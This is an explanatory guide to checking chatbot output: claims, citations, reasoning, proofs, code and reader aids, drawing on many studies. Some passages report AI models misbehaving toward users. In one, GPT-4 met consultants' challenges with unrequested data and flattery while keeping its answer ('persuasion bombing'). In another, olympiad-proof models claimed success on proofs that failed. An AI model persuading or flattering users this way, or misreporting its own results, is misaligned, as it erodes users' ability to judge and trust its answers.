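Huang and colleagues used a formal version of this rule to pick claims for experts to check. They rated each claim's importance from 5 (removing it would break the report's argument) to 1 (irrelevant). They aimed to take 40% of the claims from the top level, 35% from the next, and none from the bottom. Within each level, they favoured claims that an automatic checker had already flagged as doubtful.

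A reader without such a checker can still make a rough guess about which claims are likely to be wrong. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography. The exact figures are out of date, but models probably still make more errors about obscure subjects, because they still learn facts partly through repetition. A conflict with the reader's own note is another reason to check a claim sooner.

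The nurse should check the third claim first, because a leaflet about boosters depends on whether protection fades, and the reply contradicts what the nurse remembers. The 91% figure comes next, since readers may repeat it. The trial's size matters less. The claim about guessing is doubtful and has no citation, but the leaflet doesn't need it, so the nurse could leave it out. Someone assessing the trial would need to check it, though, because if many volunteers had guessed correctly, that might have affected how they behaved or reported symptoms.

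### Leaving the text to find evidence

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. One task was to assess an article about bullying from the American College of Pediatricians, a small advocacy group whose name resembles that of the main professional body, the American Academy of Pediatrics. The fact checkers easily identified the group's position. Most of the historians thought both organisations' sites were reliable, and the students overwhelmingly preferred the advocacy group's site, according to Stanford University's *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017).

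The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and judged it by its logo, its references or its web address. The fact checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to read about the group on other sites. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact checkers also looked through a page of search results before clicking on one, while the others often clicked on the first one.

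The groups also differed in other ways, and the study included only ten fact checkers, so it can't show how much of their success came from lateral reading. Trials can test whether teaching it to other people helps them. But the reasoning behind it is sound, and it applies even more strongly to a chatbot's reply, which has no owner whose reputation the reader can look up, so the reader has to check each claim against other sources.

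The nurse might search for "Pfizer vaccine efficacy by months since second dose" rather than "protection did not weaken", which would favour pages that repeat the claim. In the trial's report, efficacy was about 96% in the first two months after the second dose and about 84% after four months, so the third claim is false. The first two are true.

Pfizer and BioNTech paid for the trial, so a second source with no stake in the vaccine is worth having. Researchers in Israel, using national health records, also found that protection faded. News stories copied from the companies' press release would not count as independent sources, just as the copies of KPMG's 55% figure did not.

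### Checking a citation

A citation needs three checks, each of which takes longer than the one before: that the source exists, that its details are right, and that it supports the claim.

Checkers still need to confirm that references exist, because invented ones are becoming more common in published work. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in The Lancet that found an invented reference in about one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. However, a failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers were phantoms. After reading the reference lists in the papers' source files, its author put the rate at about 0.14%. Mistakes in extracting and classifying the citations had produced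 most of the original figure.

In the same re-audit, the references that were actually invented recombined parts of genuine ones. The checker therefore has to compare the title, authors, journal and year with a single record, since each may be correct but belong to a different paper.

The most common citation error in current systems is citing a real paper that does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited 4,863 citations from three AI research assistants answering biomedical questions. Only 0.7% led to nothing. One language model classified 15.9% of the real citations as not supporting the claim, and another classified 10.6% that way. These figures are rough, because both models usually read only the title and abstract, and no medical expert has confirmed the classifications. But even the lower figure is about 15 times the rate of invented citations.

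The nurse's second claim contains one of Jeong's real examples. An AI assistant wrote that vaccine efficacy remained about 91% and cited PubMed record 34407296, a study of eyes that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the assistant named the right trial, but the link was wrong.

The citation for the third claim is more deceptive. The paper by Thomas and colleagues exists, its journal and year are correct, and it is the main report on this trial. But it describes a gradual decline in protection, the opposite of what the reply states. A nurse who stopped after the first two checks would have missed this error, the only one that could ruin the leaflet.

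*Understanding before verifying* (2026) names these failures. The eye study is "unrelated" and the trial report is "contradicted". A source can also be "peripheral", if it covers the topic but not the claim, or "misreported", if the claim gets a value or an interpretation wrong. A claim that goes further than its source is only "partially supported".

The citation and the fact should be judged separately, because either can be right when the other is wrong. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an AI report that gave the correct price for Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a web page that had never existed. Under the instructions for checking citations in *CompareDR* (2026), a bad citation still counts as bad even if a good source is found later. This rule is sensible, since a reader who follows the link will still reach the bad source.

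Illingworth asks the chatbot for the exact sentence in the source that supports each claim. This makes the passage quicker to find, but he warns that a model can invent the quotation too, so the reader still has to open the source.

### Recording "not established"

Suppose the nurse looks through the trial's report and the regulators' reviews and finds nothing about what the volunteers guessed. The nurse then cannot tell whether the fourth claim is true, so the right verdict is "not established". Marking it false would imply that most volunteers did not guess correctly, and the nurse has no evidence for that either.

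The first version of FActScore did not make this distinction. Its annotators marked each relevant fact as supported or not supported. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that had been marked as unsupported, and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13 of them. In seven others, the problem was clear only from reading a whole page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have. Three were annotators' mistakes. In one, the annotator rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* because Wikipedia's article on Arbore doesn't mention it, although the article on the newspaper does.

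More recent schemes usually have a middle category. Huang and colleagues call a sentence "supported" only if sources cover every part of it and no equally credible source disagrees. They call it "contradictory" if a reliable source refutes any part and nothing equally strong supports that part, and "inconclusive" if some part is neither supported nor refuted. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has separate labels for "unverifiable" and "non-factual".

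The nurse's results look like this:

| Claim | Citation | Fact | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 44,000 people aged 16 and over | None | True | Keep, and add a source |
| About 91% effective over six months | Unrelated | True | Keep, and replace the source |
| Protection did not weaken | Contradicts the claim | False | Correct |
| Most volunteers guessed correctly | None | Not established | Leave out |

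The reply would get a FActScore of 50% with the trial's report as the source. The score is accurate, but the table is much more useful to the nurse because it identifies the claim that would have misled patients.

A checker who marks a claim "not established" should note where they looked, so that a colleague can look somewhere else. What to do with the claim depends on the stakes. A writer can keep an unconfirmed anecdote if they label it as unconfirmed, but they can't use an unconfirmed drug dose any more than a false one.

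### How much a spot check can miss

Checking four claims is manageable, but a report of a few pages may contain forty. Suppose each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all forty are right is:

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

A text with forty claims, each 98% likely to be right, is more likely than not to contain an error. For a 95% chance that all forty are right, each claim would need to be about 99.87% likely to be right, or roughly one error in 780 claims.

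Now suppose that exactly two of the forty are wrong and a reader checks ten at random. The reader misses both errors if both are among the thirty unchecked claims:

(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56

So the reader will find nothing wrong 56% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for longer checks. The times are based on Illingworth's estimate that opening a source and checking a figure takes two minutes per claim.

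| Claims checked, of 40 | Chance of missing both errors | Chance of finding both | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 6% | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 24% | 24% | 40 minutes |
| 27 | 10% | 45% | 54 minutes |
| 36 | 1% | 81% | 72 minutes |
| 40 | 0% | 100% | 80 minutes |

A spot check is better at showing that a text is unreliable than that it is reliable. If someone checks ten of a text's forty claims and finds one error, that is a good reason to distrust the other thirty. Finding no errors is only weak reassurance, because even in a long text where a quarter of the claims were wrong, ten random checks would find no error about 6% of the time.

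Ranking the claims by risk and checking the top ten makes it more likely that a checker will find the errors and can correct them. If the ranking puts each error among those ten 60% of the time, the chance of missing both errors falls from 56% to 16%. But the riskiest claims are not typical of the whole text, so estimating its error rate requires checking claims picked at random.

Errors in a text are rarely fully independent. Huang and colleagues treat claims in the same report as correlated, and a model that misreads one source may get several claims wrong at once. For the same average accuracy, clustered errors leave more texts with no errors but put more errors in the rest. After finding one error, a checker should therefore look next at the claims around it and at others from the same source.

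The table's figures are also too generous because they count every false claim that a reader checks as recognised. Huang and colleagues had doctoral students check reports on questions from their own specialities, with test claims hidden in them. The students judged only 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly, although they knew that their full pay depended on the hidden tests. Since 120 of the claims were false, the students must have recognised between 53% and 73% of the false ones. If a reader recognises 60% of the errors they check, a ten-claim spot check will miss both errors 72% of the time, and a check of all forty claims will miss both 16% of the time.

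The time and money needed to check facts vary enormously with the subject. Two annotators for *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) spent 10 to 20 seconds on each item, with the web pages already in front of them, but one pass over 20 AI research sessions still took 25 to 50 hours. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography checked. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert time to check 944 claims, including repeat rounds, and found that a single difficult claim could take hours.

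A chatbot can write forty claims in under a minute, so the easiest way to save checking time is often to ask for fewer. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, ten claims have an 82% chance of all being right, and a reader can check all ten in the time it would take to spot-check a text with forty.

### What happens when people can search

The arithmetic assumes that looking something up gives the right answer. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much search results help people judge accuracy. They showed each of 560 Americans nine answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Three were true, three contained a small error and three a large one. Some participants saw only the answers, some saw three Google results beside each one, and some had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot. All participants rated each answer's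 accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Condition | True answers | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of false answers but not of true ones, so people became better at telling them apart. Only people who searched for themselves rated true answers higher than the group without results did, and it isn't clear why. But the improvement was modest. Answers with small errors still scored about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, although about 91% of the searches had returned a correct answer.

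Nahar and colleagues either showed people search results or required them to search, whereas Yazan and colleagues let their 199 participants decide whether to search. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, which gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, in either a neutral style or a warm style with emojis. They could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

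Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two participants looked something up on ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult anything else. Participants were somewhat more likely to open a website if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. The warm style didn't change how often people checked, but it made them agree with wrong answers more often.

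Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who had just spent twenty minutes finding contradictions on other websites might have reported less trust as a result. The link between trust and checking is strong, but some of it could exist because checking lowered trust.

People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. This seems to conflict with Nahar and colleagues' result, but the two studies used very different questions. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources disagree, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. One question asked which non-primate was first shown to recognise itself in a mirror. The answer was the bottlenose dolphin, in 2001, but many pages give the Asian elephant, from a better-known study in 2006. Someone who checked the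 chatbot's "elephant" could easily find a page with the same answer and stop there. Participants often judged an answer to be true because sources agreed on it, and they saw the chatbot's answer first.

In five experiments reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), people who searched for information about false news stories became more likely to believe them. Yazan and colleagues put the increase at 18% to 22%. But in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching. Whether a search helps depends on what it returns and on whether the reader looks past the first page that agrees with the claim. For the mirror question, the reader would need to find the two studies and compare their dates.

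Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted further AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, were more accurate. They suggest doing so to avoid relying too much on one chatbot. However, their own analysis shows that although people who generally used more AI sources did better than people who used fewer, the same person did no better on the questions where they used more of them. That pattern could arise if careful or experienced people both consult more AI tools and answer more questions correctly, even if the tools themselves don't help.

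The link was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, which is when a second opinion would be most valuable, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. A second AI source might reassure people about a correct answer without helping them find an error, especially if it draws on the same misleading pages. Yazan and colleagues didn't record what the other sources told people, so we can't tell from their data whether this happened. Testing it would require randomly assigning some people to consult a second chatbot and comparing the two groups' answers on questions the first one got wrong.

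## Checking the reasoning

The nurse checked the vaccine reply one claim at a time. An argument also depends on how its claims connect, and a reader can confirm every claim without noticing that the conclusion doesn't follow. Here is a short example:

> Every prime number greater than 2 is odd. The number 97 is odd and greater than 2. Therefore 97 is prime.

All of these statements are true, even the conclusion, so looking them up would reveal no errors. But the same reasoning would "prove" that 99 is prime, when it is 9 × 11. The reasoning fails because some odd numbers are not prime, even though all primes above 2 are odd.

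Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises (the statements it starts from) are true. The argument about 97 is invalid, but checking its statements in a reference work could not have shown that, because the fault is in the inference rather than in any of the statements. Most arguments outside mathematics, such as a doctor's or an economist's, are meant to show only that the evidence makes a conclusion likely. The test for these is whether the same evidence would be just as likely if the conclusion were false.

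A wrong step in an argument can also do more damage than a wrong fact in a list. One wrong fact among forty separate ones doesn't affect the rest, but if the third step of a ten-step proof fails, everything that depends on it is no longer justified. A checker therefore has to test all ten steps to confirm that the conclusion follows.

### Six checks

1. Attempt the problem before reading the answer, even if only for a few minutes.
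2. Restate the conclusion, and list the premises it needs, including any that the text leaves out.
3. Take each step alone, and ask whether it could be false when everything before it is true.
4. Try small cases and extreme ones.
5. Look for contradictions, especially between numbers in different places.
6. Ask what you would expect to see if the conclusion were false.

Mathematicians and scientists have long taught habits like these. Some matter more than others for a given argument, as the next two examples show.

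### A proof with one bad step

> **Claim.** If n is a positive whole number and n² is a multiple of 12, then n is a multiple of 12.
>
> **Proof.** Since 12 = 3 × 4, n² is a multiple of both 3 and 4. Now 3 is prime and divides n × n, so it divides n. By the same reasoning, 4 divides n. Because 3 and 4 have no common factor, their product also divides n. Hence n is a multiple of 12.

A reader who attempts the problem first can settle it quickly. Of the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, only 36 is a multiple of 12. Its square root, 6, is not a multiple of 12, so the claim is false.

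A reader who went straight to the proof would have to test its steps. The only premise is that n² is a multiple of 12, so n² is a multiple of 3 and of 4. The step from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n" is also sound, because a prime that divides a product must divide at least one of the numbers multiplied together.

The step "By the same reasoning, 4 divides n" fails. The reasoning about 3 relied on 3 being prime, and 4 isn't. Since 4 is 2 × 2, n × n can be divisible by 4 even when n has only one factor of 2, as in 6 × 6. The rest of the proof is fine, because any number divisible by both 3 and 4 is a multiple of 12.

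Trying cases works only if the reader picks the right ones. Someone who tried 12 and 24 would see the claim hold both times. The last check on the list helps here. If the claim were false, some number that isn't a multiple of 12 would have a square that is, so the reader can look for one. Examples are 6, 18 and 30. Looking for contradictions would not have helped, because the proof is consistent with itself.

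Finding the bad step shows that the proof fails, but not that the claim is false, because people and models both write bad proofs of true statements. We know this claim is false because 6 is a counterexample. Part of the proof is still valid: it shows that 3 divides n, and similar reasoning with the prime 2 shows that 2 divides n, so n must be a multiple of 6.

### A causal argument from true figures

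> Last year, 1,000 pupils could take a free evening maths course. Of the 400 who attended, 320 (80%) passed the summer exam. Of the 600 who did not, 360 (60%) passed. The course therefore raised the pass rate by 20 percentage points. If every pupil had attended, about 120 more would have passed.

Suppose the counts match the school's records. The percentages are right, and 20% of 600 is 120, so a fact-checker would find no errors before the word "therefore".

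A reader who stopped there and tried to explain the gap might think that the course worked, or that keener pupils signed up for it. Chance is not a plausible explanation with groups this large, because the gap is about seven times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference).

Restating the argument shows that the text assumes, without saying so, that the pupils who attended the course would have passed at the same 60% rate as the others if they hadn't attended. The forecast of 120 extra passes also assumes that the course would have helped the absent pupils just as much. The first assumption matters because the course may not have caused all of the difference in pass rates. For example, if it had admitted only pupils who had already passed a mock exam, nobody would give it all the credit for their results.

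The most useful check is to ask what the figures would look like if the course had no effect. The table shows one possible set of such figures, with pupils grouped by their marks from the year before.

| Earlier marks | Attended | Of these, passed | Did not attend | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 320 | 288 (90%) | 240 | 216 (90%) |
| Poor | 80 | 32 (40%) | 360 | 144 (40%) |
| All pupils | 400 | 320 (80%) | 600 | 360 (60%) |

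Pupils with good marks passed 90% of the time whether or not they attended the course, and pupils with poor marks passed 40% of the time either way. The whole 20-point gap comes from who signed up, since 80% of those who attended had good marks, compared with 40% of those who didn't. In this version, sending everyone on the course would have produced no extra passes.

The real breakdown might be quite different and show that the course helped. The summary fits both a useful course and a useless one, so we can't tell from it which this was. Comparing pupils with similar earlier marks would be better evidence. Assigning places by lottery would be better still, since the pupils who got places would differ from those who didn't only by chance.

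A reader can also quickly check the figures for contradictions. They imply that 680 of the 1,000 pupils passed, or 68%, so if another page of the report put the overall pass rate at 75%, one of the numbers would have to be wrong.

### Proofs written by models

Experts have graded models' proofs step by step, which shows where the reasoning tends to fail. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. They tested six models within hours of the problems' release and five later, including the four that scored highest. Each model attempted every problem four times. Four judges with olympiad experience, two to each problem, marked the proofs out of 7.

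The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 models averaged 2 points or fewer. Despite these scores, almost every attempt included a claim to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded. The exceptions were two attempts by OpenAI's o3, which included a statement that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

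The judges recorded the first serious mistake in each failed proof. Flawed logic was the most common kind, followed by false or unproved assumptions, hopeless strategies, and errors in algebra or arithmetic. Most of the models calculated well, so a reader who checked only the algebra would have accepted many invalid proofs.

Claude 3.7 made a mistake like the one in the proof about 12. It established a result for a single case, wrote "Continuing this logic", and treated the result as proved for every case. o3-mini often skipped an essential step by calling it "trivial". Phrases like these are good places to stop and write out the missing reasoning. Clear presentation was not a sign of correct reasoning, since o3-mini and o1-pro generally wrote well-organised solutions but averaged only 0.9 and 1.2 points.

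Those scores are now out of date. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Marking was stricter than in the 2025 study, with 0 points for any proof that left an essential step unproved. But none of the 18 runs of four weaker models solved Problem 3, so readers still need to know which model wrote a proof and how hard the problem was.

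Checking such proofs remains slow. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a panel of three models graded attempts at the 2026 USA olympiad, and the research team then reviewed every solution by hand. Small wording problems in the marking scheme had often misled the models. Many of the geometry solutions also ran to pages of algebra, which take a lot of work to follow even when every line is right.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

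A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, where every definition and rule of inference is exact. The author writes the statement to prove, then the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. The kernel would reject the proof about 12 at the step about 4, even if the words "by the same reasoning" sounded natural.

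If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. The reader no longer needs to check the steps, whether a person or a model wrote them. But as Petrov and colleagues note, a formal checker can reject an otherwise valid proof because of a minor error.

Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. The proof is correct for Lean's version of subtraction, but a reader who assumed ordinary subtraction would believe something false.

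A formal statement can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other. No number meets them, so any conclusion about numbers that do can be proved. A reader should translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, look up the definitions it uses, and find at least one example that meets its conditions. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, which shows whether the author assumed a difficult part instead of proving it. These steps are usually far less work than checking the proof, which may be thousands of lines long.

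### Code that passes simple tests

Programs are easier to test than most arguments because anyone with a computer can run them. The difficulty is choosing the inputs. Suppose a model writes this Python function to work out how many pages a list will fill:

```python
def pages_needed(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page + 1
```

The symbol // divides and drops the remainder, so 25 // 10 is 2. The function adds 1 for the last, partly filled page. That sounds reasonable, and it gives the right answer for most inputs.

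| Items | Items per page | Pages needed | Function's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 101 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The function fails whenever the items fill the last page exactly, because there is no partly filled page to add. With ten items per page, that happens for one item count in ten. Three random tests would all pass about 73% of the time, and ten would all pass about 35% of the time. A test with 20 items would always reveal the fault. The correct formula is `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page`.

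A tester should therefore look for boundaries, the points where the right answer changes or a rule stops applying. Here they include zero items, one full page, and one item more or less than a full page. The tester also needs to work out the right answer before running the program, since someone who has just seen "3" on the screen may easily believe that 20 items need three pages.

Wen and colleagues' judges faced this problem with longer programs, which could pass all their tests and still be wrong. Having the same model write the tests may not help, because if the program is based on a wrong reading of the task, the tests may be too.

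### Step-by-step explanations in medicine

A doctor has to judge whether the findings support a diagnosis, because a diagnosis can't be run to see whether it fails. A model's explanation might make that judgment easier. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in a 2026 experiment with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' experience (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*).

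Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a model. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong advice followed |
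|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, 9.7 points above the list and 7.2 above the diagnosis alone. The list did badly when its first entry was wrong, perhaps because five options seemed complete.

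Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. The comparison with the list fits that explanation, but radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time whether it came with steps or as a bare diagnosis. Both rates are based on very few cases, since GPT-4 got only four of the 20 wrong when it gave steps.

Flaws in the explanation didn't deter the radiologists either. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for faulty reasons, 94.0% followed it, compared with 90.8% when the reasons were sound. This suggests that they were mostly judging the diagnosis and not the steps, which may be sensible, because a radiologist who recognises the disease doesn't need GPT-4's reasons.

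Some of the 12.2-point gain must also have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the steps had no significant effect. The steps still had an advantage when the researchers analysed all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that step-by-step advice from this model led to better diagnoses, but weaker evidence that the steps helped anyone find errors.

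The paper also cites research that complicates the advice to attempt a problem first. Diagnostic software helped doctors more when they saw its suggestions before forming their own hypotheses than when they saw them afterwards. People who have already committed to an answer may dismiss good advice as well as bad. The reader should therefore compare a first attempt with the model's answer and recheck both if they disagree.

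### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Princeton and Microsoft, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had written the answers in advance with the help of ChatGPT and Perplexity.

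| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. In signal detection terms, the hit rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2% and the false-alarm rate from 32.8% to 21.8%, so the main change was in response bias. Sources alone raised the hit rate to 31.8% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 26.6%, so sensitivity improved. Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

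Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. With only three contradictory explanations, some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Agreement was still strikingly common, given that each explanation was a single paragraph and people needed no specialist knowledge to spot the contradictions.

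The two experiments probably got different results partly because the model was right more often in one than in the other. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 4.6. Because half the answers were wrong, the net gain in accuracy was about 3 points. If 80% of the answers had been right, as GPT-4's step-by-step diagnoses were, the same two changes would have raised accuracy by about 8 points. When a model is usually right, explanations can improve people's accuracy on average even while leading them to accept more of its mistakes.

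Knowledge probably matters too. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan and years of other cases, but Kim and colleagues chose questions whose answers few people knew. An explanation gives an expert more to check, but a reader who can't check it may find it reassuring, as people did with the longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study. To separate these causes, researchers could give experts and non-experts the same wrong answers, with and without steps, and measure how many each group rejected.

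### Asking a model to defend its answer

Asking a model to justify a doubtful answer may not reveal an error, because a model can usually produce a justification for a wrong answer too. Kim and colleagues created the explanations for Theta's wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. These explanations were similar to ChatGPT's ordinary ones, and nine of the 12 contained no contradiction.

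According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 in a study to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, and in many of them the consultants pushed back by asking GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions.

GPT-4 first answered such challenges with more statistics supporting its original recommendation. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mixture of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

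The label may be unfair. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might defend a recommendation in much the same way. It is also reasonable for a model to defend its answer when a user asks it to justify one. The size of the study is unclear too, since *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. But these objections don't remove the practical problem that a strong defence is evidence for an answer only if the model defends right answers better than wrong ones.

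If a model gives way when challenged, that isn't reliable evidence that its first answer was wrong either. *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona, 2026) describes tests of seven older models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When told the same falsehood repeatedly, some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. Four of the seven always corrected their errors when given a second chance, so a challenge can produce a better answer, but the reader still has to check whether it is right.

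A long defence also gives the reader more to check. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at persuasion, mainly by supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the number of checkable claims was the best predictor of how persuasive a model was, and that the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. At Illingworth's two minutes per claim, a reply with ten new statistics takes 20 minutes to check, though a model can generate it in a few seconds.

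Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". The participants gave the same final answer both times in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and some said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Repetition is poor evidence that an answer is right, because a model that has made a mistake once may well make it again.

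The BCG researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat. To check reasoning, it is more useful to request something the reader can test independently than to ask "Are you sure?" The reader could request the working for one named step, the data behind a causal claim, or an input on which a program might fail. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study had to decide whether Tesla launched its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT gave the car's launch year as 2008 and later as 2006. The participant noticed the contradiction, spent three more rounds verifying individual facts, and got the right answer.

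## Using second models, highlights and warnings

Readers can also get help from outside the conversation, such as a warning, a coloured passage, a button or a second model's opinion. An aid that is the same for every answer doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so it can improve detection only by getting readers to use knowledge or effort they would not otherwise have used. An aid that varies with the text can indicate which parts are wrong, but readers then depend on the aid being right.

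### General warnings

The simplest aid is a sentence warning people that the chatbot may be wrong. Nahar, Seo and colleagues tested such a warning on 419 Americans in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024). They used general-knowledge questions and answers from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Each person saw six true answers, six with minor fabrications and six with major ones. In one answer, the colour white became "pale violet" in the minor version and "neon green" in the major one. About half of the participants also saw a warning beside every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The table gives the participants' average accuracy ratings, from 1 to 5.

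| Condition | True answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers and left those of true ones almost unchanged, so it helped people tell the two apart. But the effect was small. People rated 32% of minor fabrications as inaccurate with the warning, up from 25% without it, and 57% of major ones, up from 48%. The warning also didn't change how willing people were to like and share false answers.

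The warning may have worked by prompting people to use what they already knew. Nahar and colleagues avoided obscure topics, and point out that extra motivation doesn't help a reader who lacks the relevant knowledge. The warning also suited this material better than it would suit most chatbot conversations, because two-thirds of the answers were false.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a warning with two other aids. For each of two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, 400 participants gave an answer, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time, and then answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group's advice had words highlighted in pink or red where GPT-4o's uncertainty was high. A third group got an argument that implied an answer without stating it.

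The table covers cases where the advice conflicted with a person's first answer. Rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, and rejecting right advice counts as a false alarm. The d′ values are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates.

| Aid | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
| Unsure words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 |
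| Answer only implied | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |

Highlighting raised the hit rate by 18 points but also raised the false-alarm rate by 14, so it mostly made people more suspicious overall. The reminder was the only aid that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. That result comes from two questions, and no aid improved the balance in the experiment's other task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar.

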